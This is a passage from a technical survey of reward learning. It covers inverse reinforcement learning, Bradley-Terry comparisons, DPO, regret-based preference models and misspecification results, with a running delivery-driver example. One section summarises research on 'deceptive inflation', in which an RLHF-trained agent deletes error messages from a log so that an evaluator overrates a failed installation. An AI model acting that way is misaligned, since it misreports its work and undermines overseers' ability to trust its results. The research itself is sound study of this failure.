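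One assumption is that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm starts at the final step and works backwards, looking for the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. It records a switch where that stretch ends, then begins another. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible switches in polynomial time, which is unusual because minimising a count of changes is hard in general. The other assumption is that the reward at every time is a combination of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. Finding the smallest number of features is harder, so they solve a convex approximation instead. Both assumptions are forms of Occam's razor, and a person whose tastes drift a little every day would violate the first.

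### Describing the set or picking one member

A program that plans with a learned reward usually needs a single function, so most methods use a rule to choose one from the feasible set. Ng and Russell use linear programming to find the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly use a support vector machine, a standard method for separating groups by a wide margin. For a driver who always takes a, with payments between 0 and 16 and a small penalty on large rewards, Ng and Russell's rule gives 16 at X and 0 at Y and Z. This avoids the zero reward, but the sizes come from the limits, not from the driver's behavior.

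Feature matching avoids the choice. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected feature totals have the same return whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng therefore look for a policy whose totals are close to the expert's. They guarantee that it performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward, even though the learner may never identify that reward. The guarantee depends on having the right features. If the only feature is visits to X, a driver who always takes b and one who chooses among a, b and c at random both have an expected total of 1/2. But the second driver reaches Y only a third as often, and so does worse if the first driver's actual goal is to reach Y.

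Maximum entropy methods choose the most random policy that matches the totals, here the random one. Equivalently, they choose the reward that makes the observed choices most probable under the noisy model. For the driver who takes the three options 79.8%, 17.8% and 2.4% of the time, this recovers the true gaps of 3 and 7. For a driver who always takes a, it pushes the payments to their limits and again gives 16, 0 and 0. Cao and colleagues note that many of these methods implicitly treat the value function as constant, as if the demonstrator ignored the future.

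Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that the split is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the data cover a suitably connected set of states, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

The choice of rule matters when conditions change. Suppose the road to X closes and the driver can go only to Y or Z. Under the reward of 16, 0 and 0 she would be indifferent, but under R1 she would prefer Y by 1. The feasible set contains some rewards that favour Y and others that favour Z, so a learner that keeps the whole set can detect that her preference is uncertain and prompt her for it. But the set is infinite, so a program can store it only as a list of inequalities or a membership test. To act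 without her answer, the program still needs a way to choose, such as averaging over the set, which a later section describes.

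## What comparisons between outcomes reveal about the reward

A program that can question the driver doesn't have to wait for her to act. It can describe two trips, even ones she would never choose, and ask which she prefers. People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score one. Comparisons are the main evidence in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the learned reward.

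### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most methods assume that people answer with a particular kind of noise. If G(ξ₁) and G(ξ₂) are the returns of two trajectories, a person prefers ξ₁ with probability

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = exp(βG(ξ₁)) / (exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂))) = σ(β(G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β sets how reliable the person is. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It applies the Boltzmann-rational model of the previous section to outcomes instead of actions. A learner who knows β can turn the formula round:

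G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) = (1/β) log[P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) / P(ξ₂ ≻ ξ₁)].

Under R1 with β = 1/2, the driver prefers a trip to X over a trip to Y 95.3% of the time, X over Z 97.1% of the time, and Y over Z 62.2% of the time. The learner recovers reward gaps of 6, 7 and 1, respectively, from these percentages.

The driver can compare the two outcomes of b directly, so her comparisons, unlike her behaviour in a single environment, can also show whether their rewards are 11 and 5 or 13 and 3. With a reward gap of 6 she prefers X 95.3% of the time, and with a gap of 10 she would prefer it 99.3% of the time. So a reward learned from comparisons can still be right for b after roadworks change the odds of each outcome.

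### Fragments, full trajectories and gambles

How much the answers determine depends on what the person compares. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work this out for unlimited data and a known β:

| What the person compares | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|
| Fragments of trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Full trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
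| Fragments, without noise | at least the scale, and at most any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Full trajectories, without noise | at least the scale, and everything that noisy comparisons leave open |
| Gambles over full trajectories, without noise | the scale, and everything that noisy comparisons leave open |

Suppose the van stops for fuel on the way to X. Comparisons of full trips show that this trip is worth 7 more than a trip to Z, but not how much of the reward comes from each leg. Comparing fragments removes this ambiguity because the person can judge each leg separately. It also fixes the zero level, because an empty fragment has a return of 0. For example, the driver prefers a trip to Y over no trip 92.4% of the time under R1, but if every payment were 5 lower, she would choose each option half the time.

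### Why errors carry information

If the driver never makes a mistake, she always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and the learner finds out only this order. The order doesn't determine whether she should take a sure trip to Y or a new road that leads to X or Z with equal probability. Under R1, the new road is better because its average reward is 7.5 and Y's reward is 5. If Y's reward were 8, the sure trip would be better, but her ranking would be the same. If she sometimes made mistakes, the learner could tell the two cases apart, because she would choose Y over Z 62% of the time if Y's reward were 5 and 88% of the time if it were 8.

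*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives a similar example. A safe action yields a reward of 0, and a risky one yields a prize half the time and −10 otherwise. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and the safe one is better if the prize is 9, but error-free rankings of the outcomes are the same in both cases.

The learner can also infer the sizes of rewards without noise, by offering gambles, as in the previous section, or by asking about longer fragments. If she prefers one trip to X over two trips to Y but not over three, the reward for X is between two and three times the reward for Y. How precisely an error-free ranking of fragments determines the reward therefore depends on which fragments the environment allows.

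### When the noise has a different form

All this relies on errors becoming rarer at a known rate as the gap grows. Suppose the driver instead picks the wrong trip 5% of the time, however large the gap is, because she sometimes presses the wrong button. Her answers then reveal only how she ranks the trips. A learner who assumes Boltzmann noise and sees each pair equally often will place Y halfway between X and Z, whatever the payments are.

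Smaller mistakes about the noise distort the inferred rewards less. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a family of models in which an increasing function turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. Bradley–Terry is the case in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. A learner that assumed normal noise and used only the driver's answers about X against Y and Y against Z would estimate the ratio of the two reward gaps as about 5.4 instead of 6.

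The noise can also vary from question to question. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) multiplies each reward gap by an attention factor, which is small when raters can't easily notice the difference, and adds a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. An even split could then mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters miss. More data of the same kind can't settle which, because for any reward function, some pattern of habits reproduces the observed choices exactly.

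Varying attention can even make a Bradley–Terry fit rank a worse answer above a better one. In an example from Xing, three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose raters prefer the best answer to each of the others 60% of the time, and the middle answer to the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. Most raters then prefer the better answer in every pair. But if raters see each pair equally often, the fit ranks answers by their share of wins, so it puts the middle answer first, with 64% against 60% for the best.

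Low attention also makes each label less informative. Suppose a learner must identify the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error. If the difference in reward times the attention factor is 0.1, the learner needs at least 324 labels, and halving the attention factor roughly quadruples that number.

A learner can partly test whether any single reward explains the data. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any cycle of options must sum to zero. For the driver, they are 3 for X over Y, 0.5 for Y over Z and −3.5 for Z over X. Xing checked 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and an excess this large less than 1% of the time. Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles, so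 inattention may not be the cause. The effect is also small. After a correction for noise, the best single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison.

A perfect fit doesn't prove that the scores measure what anyone wants. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) considers a dataset in which a "good" generator writes the winning responses and a "bad" one independently writes the losing ones. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the good generator writes it and how often the bad one does. If the good generator writes a response 8% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. When the data don't fit the model, training finds the scores whose predictions best match the recorded choices on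 average over the pairs in the dataset, so the scores depend on which pairs are included.

### Language models and the constant for each prompt

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat token-by-token text generation as an MDP\R with known, deterministic transitions. Reward modelling usually takes a coarser view, in which the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is a single action, and the run then ends. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model becomes

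P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

with β absorbed into the scale of r. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to r changes nothing, because both responses gain the same amount. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the zero level of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. This is potential shaping with Φ(x) = −f(x). The potential can differ between prompts because raters never compare responses to different prompts.

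The missing constants don't affect the best policy. A language model doesn't choose its prompts, so the best policy depends only on which responses are better for each prompt. But the constants matter if a developer compares scores across prompts. A score of 102 on one prompt and 11 on another doesn't show that the first user got a better answer, and the comparisons don't justify a rule that withholds every response scoring below 20.

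*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the same problem arises between domains. If raters compare poems only with poems, the data don't show how poems rank against anything else. A trained reward model still outputs a number for every response, but its architecture and training determine the constant. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only the weights that affect differences. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, is the same for both responses, so comparisons can't identify its weight. Analysts therefore usually fix a normalisation.

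### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the free constant to avoid training a separate reward model. The usual RLHF objective rewards good responses and penalises departures from a reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is

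π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But the last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison:

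P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(λ log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − λ log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model itself until these probabilities match the raters' choices. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model writes A 20% of the time, and raters prefer A to B 75% of the time. With λ = 1, the reward gap is log 3, so the odds of A triple from 1:4 to 3:4, and the trained model writes A 43% of the time.

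The formula without the Z(x) term also defines a reward, here 0.76 for the first response and −0.34 for the second. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every group of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt contains exactly one reward of this form. The constants depend on the choice of reference model, so they contain no information about the raters. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO performed about as well as standard RLHF or better. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from standard RLHF.

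DPO still depends on the raters' choices, and even error-free choices reveal only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are. Suppose a language model can't tell three kinds of question apart and must answer all of them in the same style. A careful style earns a reward of 8 on each kind. A quick style earns 9, 9 and 0. The careful style is better overall, by 24 to 18, but raters prefer the quick style on two of the three kinds. If the quick style earned 7 on the third kind, it would be better overall, by 25 to 24, but the raters' choices would be the same.

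Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general version in a simplified model of training. For any training method, there is some true utility for which the result falls far short of the best attainable one, even with unlimited error-free comparisons. The ratio of the best attainable utility to the utility achieved grows at least with the square root of the number of available strategies. They also show that some forms of noise in the comparisons don't help. For example, if people choose each response with probability proportional to its utility, doubling all the utilities for one prompt leaves those probabilities unchanged, so how much that prompt matters can't be inferred from the choices.

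### Judging by regret

Bradley–Terry, as used so far, assumes that people judge a trajectory by its total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge it by its regret, meaning how much expected return its actions gave up:

regret(ξ) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here V* is the best expected return from a state, and Q* is the expected return from taking an action and then acting optimally. The person prefers the trajectory with less regret, with the same kind of noise. At the depot under R1, the regret is 0 for a, 3 for b and 7 for c, whatever place the van happens to reach. With β = 1/2, the two models predict different answers:

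| Comparison | First trip preferred, by total reward | First trip preferred, by regret |
|---|---|---|
| X by a against X by b | 50% | 82% |
| X by b against Y by b | 95% | 50% |
| Y by b against Z by c | 62% | 88% |

A person who judges by regret doesn't give b credit for a lucky trip to X. Knox and colleagues prove that, over all pairs of segments of a given length, such answers identify the set of optimal policies with or without noise, while answers based on total reward don't always. Apart from the problem with gambles, comparisons between segments of equal length can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 higher per step, the agent gains 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. The fragments in the earlier table avoid this because they can differ in length. Comparisons between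 single-step segments also give no information about the discount factor.

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare short routes in a delivery game. The regret model predicted their preferences better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely outside their expertise. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to bring people's answers closer to the model the learner assumes.

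Confusing the two models can be harmless in a fixed environment. If the driver judges by regret but the learner assumes she judges by total reward, it will learn rewards of 0, −3 and −7 for a, b and c, up to a constant. These rank all policies correctly. But if b starts reaching X nine times in ten, the true gap between a and b shrinks to 0.6 while the learned gap stays at 3, so the learner loses the advantage that comparisons of outcomes had over demonstrations.

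### Judging from partial observations

People may also see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees observations o, forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced them, and compares the expected returns under that belief. Suppose the van's owner knows the payments in R1 but sees only a receipt, which is the same for X and Y. If the owner thinks the two places are equally likely, they will value the receipt at 8. A learner who assumes that the owner saw everything will then assign 8 to both places and treat a and b as equally good, and so may lose 3 per trip.

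An agent can exploit such gaps. In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software, and an evaluator sees only a log from which the agent can remove error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 10, a failed one −10 and skipping it 0, and the installation works 40% of the time. Skipping is best, since trying returns −2 on average. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the agent skipped the installation, so an empty log is worth −2. Trying while hiding errors then appears to be worth

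0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8,

and standard RLHF trains the agent to do it.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true reward to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with details that the evaluator doesn't want. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal only for the learned reward must show at least one of these faults compared with a policy that is optimal only for the true reward. The result also covers DPO.

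Modelling the person's belief correctly helps but may not be enough. If the learner knows how the owner interprets receipts, it can infer that X and Y average 4 more than Z. Payments of 5 at X and 11 at Y fit this as well as 11 at X and 5 at Y, but they make b better than a. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which policy is best. Standard RLHF failed in each of four small tests with simulated evaluators. Including the belief model led to the optimal policy in three of them, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the data still left the return ambiguous.

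The learner may also have to infer hidden states. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error in the learned reward in that case and finds that errors in the learner's beliefs about those states contribute to the bound separately from the noise in the answers.

### Combining kinds of data

A second kind of data reduces ambiguity only if it rules out rewards that are consistent with the first. Suppose the driver ranks X above Y above Z without error, and a separate demonstration shows her taking the new road, an even gamble between X and Z, instead of a sure trip to Y. The ranking doesn't show whether Y's reward is above the average of X's and Z's. The demonstration shows that Y's reward is no higher than that average, but not whether X or Z is better. Using both therefore leaves fewer possible rewards than using either alone.

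In other cases, the second source adds nothing if data is unlimited. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories, for example, already determine everything that noisy demonstrations in the same environment could show. With limited data, the demonstrations may still help. In the receipt example, more receipts would not resolve the ambiguity, but it disappears if the owner learns from a few full reports where the van went and compares X with Y directly.

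Ratings of single responses can also supply what comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the value of each response as normally distributed, with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons alone can't identify both. With three responses, for example, there are three choice probabilities and four unknowns, even after fixing the zero level and the scale. Also asking whether each response exceeds each of two fixed standards makes both identifiable. Suppose the standards are 0 and 10, and a response exceeds the first in 84% of judgements and the second in 16%. Each standard then lies one standard deviation from the mean, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 5. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found that language models trained with feedback about the strength of preferences got higher ratings and did better on preference benchmarks.

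To combine sources, the learner needs a correct model of each. Suppose the driver answers questions with β = 1 but the learner assumes β = 1/2. From her answers, it will infer a gap of 12 between X and Y instead of the true 6, while her driving, modeled correctly, still implies 6. The learner can tell from the conflict that at least one of its models is wrong, but not which one.

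## Inferring the reward when the demonstrator's rationality is also unknown

A learner that doesn't know which behavioural model is right might try to infer both the model and the reward from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can never determine both, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

### Planners and rewards

Their argument starts from the premise that behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward. A planner is a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of a person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. For a driver who always takes a, all of these pairs are compatible:

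| Planner | Reward | Best action under that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest return | R1 | a |
| Takes the action with the lowest return | −R1 | c |
| Ignores the reward and always takes a | 0 everywhere | all equal |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for a, 0 for b and c | a |

A machine that tried to help the driver by maximising −R1 would take her to Z every day, which is the worst outcome under R1.

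This premise barely restricts how people decide, because a planner can be any function from rewards to policies, but it does assume that a person has a reward function that exists apart from her choices. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. One can call this a bias in the planner, but these people may have had no fixed valuation to distort.

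The next premise, that many planner-reward pairs produce the same behaviour, is easy to prove. A planner can return π whatever reward it receives, so every reward function R is compatible with π. Observing behaviour in new environments doesn't remove the ambiguity, because if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, applying −p to −R always gives the same policy as applying p to R. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. We can use either theory to predict the driver, but the choice matters when we act on her behalf.

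The ambiguities in earlier sections were mostly milder, because many left the best policy in the same environment unchanged. Here, Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Everitt and colleagues that for any policy the learner follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Whether simplicity can decide

Saying that a driver hates X but always picks the worst action by her own standards seems a needlessly complicated explanation of her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the true pair of reward and rationality is the simplest one. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

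A short piece of code can produce the policy from any compatible pair by running p on R. Another short piece of code can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by combining a reward of zero with a planner that outputs the policy whatever its input. The degenerate pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest compatible pair, and it may be shorter. For example, if the three payments at the depot are whole numbers from 0 to 16, specifying them takes about 12 bits, while specifying one of three actions takes fewer than 2.

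*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's argument for inferring rewards, which is that a reward is usually the shorter description when there are many choices to explain. For a thousand depots, "maximises R1" is much shorter than a list of a thousand choices. But a degenerate planner can use the short description too, by calculating the best action under R1 and taking it regardless of the reward it receives. The true explanation is then inside the planner, and the reward in the pair is still zero.

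A weaker point in the argument is the meaning of "about as simple". A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits favours the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. If the true pair were the shortest by 10 bits, Occam's razor would work quite well. Which pair is shortest also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0", and they restrict their result to languages in which the conversions above are short. A pair and its negative differ by a couple of minus signs, and a language built around minimising could favour the wrong one.

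The argument therefore also depends on the true pair being more complex than the degenerate ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. One of their reasons is that human biases are intricate. For instance, the anchoring effect of irrelevant numbers seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of a person must include such details. But these details are also part of the policy, so they make the degenerate pairs more complex too. The conjecture therefore depends on whether separating biases from preferences takes information that the policy doesn't contain.

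As evidence that it does, Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. These findings support the conjecture if the "true" pair means the one that human judges would endorse. If there is an independent fact about what someone wants, disagreement among judges shows only that the fact is hard to find.

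Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Even if the measure counts a program's running time, the planner that ignores its input is almost as simple as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has a very simple planner or a very simple reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex might not work either, because a pair could meet this requirement by using one degenerate explanation in half of the states and another in the rest.

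### Assumptions that would decide

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or rationality, which it can't derive from observation. They compare this to Hume's point that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

The most natural assumption is that people are roughly rational. This excludes the driver who maximises her own misery, but not the other degenerate pairs, because always taking a is perfectly rational if the reward is zero or if the driver is rewarded for whatever she does. The learner must also assume that the planner would respond sensibly to other rewards, which rules out the planner that ignores them. Tying rewards to places rules out a reward for action a itself. If the roads from the depot change so that b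 always leads to X and a to Y, a driver who wants to reach X will switch to b, while a driver who likes taking a will not.

Another approach is to look at how the person decides. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and infer from his confident manner that his cards are better. Her action is the same in both cases, but if she were a computer program, the code would show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

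### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions help. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and also either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

One approach represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards in some tasks are known, the learner adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's choices in those tasks. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in the other tasks until the network's choices match the demonstrator's there too. If no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network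 and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues used 12 simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Six were an optimal agent and agents with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much true reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum:

| Planner used for inference | Average share of the maximum |
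|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network and rewards learned together, starting near optimality | 86.4% |
| Network and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 71.9% |

The learner that started from scratch shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted more of the demonstrator's actions in new grids than the learner that started near optimality (72% against 64%), but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

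Shah and colleagues concluded that the errors of neural planning outweighed the benefits of learning biases. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner reached 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the network learned from known rewards. But the learned planners did better on average over all 12 demonstrators, because the exact planner did very badly when its assumption about the demonstrator was wrong, reaching only 8.7% with a Boltzmann-rational one.

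*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses examples with known rewards to train a model that maps behaviour directly to rewards, without modelling the demonstrator's planner. The method came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however bad they were. It requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

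All methods of this kind need examples in which someone already knows the reward. Such examples are easy to produce in simulation, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters have no independent access to what real people want. If experimenters rely on people's own reports, any unrecognised bias in those reports becomes part of the training data.

A compromise is to assume a particular type of bias and estimate only its details. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes odd behaviour to imperfect memory and infers how a person's memory fails, assuming both the person and the learner know the dynamics. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own rationality parameter, because demonstrators attend to some features and neglect others. Its robot asks for extra demonstrations in which the person attends to a neglected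 feature, and treats these as better evidence about that feature. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a demonstrator's policy stays fixed, so the learner can study someone who is still learning the task.

### What a slightly wrong model can tolerate

Most applications assume a standard model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what "close enough" means. Let g be the process that really turns the true reward R* into behaviour, and let f be the model that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R_h for which

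f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*. Equivalence can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f differ from g, that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
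|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong β |

Suppose the driver's reward is R1 but her choices follow no standard formula, and she takes actions a, b and c 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A learner who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1/2 infers that a is worth 2 log(60/30) = 1.4 more than b and 2 log(60/10) = 3.6 more than c. The learner correctly identifies a as the best action, but prefers b to a policy that takes action a 60% of the time and c otherwise, although under R1 that policy returns 8.2 and b returns 8. A learner who assumes the driver is optimal concludes that all three actions are equally good, because she sometimes takes each of them.

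The two noisy models aren't always interchangeable. In the earlier example, the driver first chooses between the depot and a fixed job. If the job pays 11.2, it is better than the depot, which returns at most 11. But a maximum causal entropy driver with β = 1/2 values the depot at 11.45, including the bonus for random choice, so she chooses it 53% of the time. A learner who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the depot is better.

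A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how suboptimal a demonstrator can look to a learner that assumes the wrong β. The bound grows with the square of the relative error in β, so doubling the error from 10% to 20% quadruples the bound.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong odds

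Skalse and Abate also proved that no standard model is robust to wrong transition probabilities, or to a wrong discount factor except where actions don't affect what happens next. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that small errors are not always as harmless as they had expected. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can leave the inferred and true rewards at least 0.5 apart in STARC distance, where 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. By comparison, R1 and its version with −1 at Y are only 0.23 apart.

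Potential shaping and S′-redistribution cause the problem here, as they do when someone uses a learned reward in a new environment. The data can't rule out large reward changes of either kind, and these changes are generally harmless only under the discount factor and transition probabilities that the learner assumed.

The error is often moderate when the rewards are of ordinary size. Suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.95 per day is indifferent between 10 today and an unknown payment in 30 days. The payment must be 10/0.95³⁰, or about 47. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.96 infers 34, which is 27% too low, and the error would be larger for a longer delay.

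Wrong odds cause similar errors. Suppose rewards depend only on the place, and the learner thinks that b reaches X half the time, while the driver knows that it now does so nine times in ten. If the reward at X is really 6 higher than at Y, she acts as if a were worth only 0.6 more than b, and the learner infers a difference of 1.2 between X and Y. If b really reaches X 51% of the time, the learner infers a difference of 5.88. But if the rewards for b can differ from those for a, S′-redistribution can again make b look better than a under the true odds. The same errors arise if the learner knows the true odds and the driver is mistaken about them.

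These theorems compare the true and inferred rewards under a single discount factor and a single set of odds. If the learner uses the same wrong values for inference and planning, the mistakes can cancel. Under the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward must reproduce which action the driver favours in each state, so the learner still finds her best policy in the same environment. The mistakes do harm when someone uses the reward in a different environment or reads it as a description of what the driver wants. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a reward inferred from a wrong model is still well defined, but it may not be the person's own.

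*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also shows that small errors in the observed policy can matter. If the driver's rewards were a thousandth of R1, she would choose almost at random. Her choice probabilities would differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point from those under the opposite reward, so a tiny error could reverse the inferred ranking. The reversal would have little effect in absolute terms, because the best and worst actions differ by only 0.007. Under R1 itself, overestimating c's frequency as 3.4% instead of 2.4%, and underestimating b's by the same amount, changes the inferred gap between a and c only from 7 to 6.3.

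### How bad the errors are in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But this demonstrator is contrived, because she departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

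Their positive result assumes that the probability of each action, under both the person's real behaviour and the model of it, is strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real behaviour and the model, averaged over the states that the person visits, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the inferred reward, either with simulated biases or with a bias estimated from human play.

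Skalse and Abate object that the result assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rules out the ambiguity behind their own theorems. They also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails. The two sets of results are compatible. Small mistakes can be disastrous when large changes to the reward can't be detected from the data, and assumptions that restrict the reward can prevent this if they are true.

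A large error in the model of the demonstrator can make learning from demonstrations worse than ignoring them. Chan and colleagues found this when a learner treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational. They simulated eight departures from rational planning, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, each of which changes one part of the equation that an optimal planner solves. In small random decision processes with 64 candidate rewards, they calculated how much probability the learner would give to the true reward.

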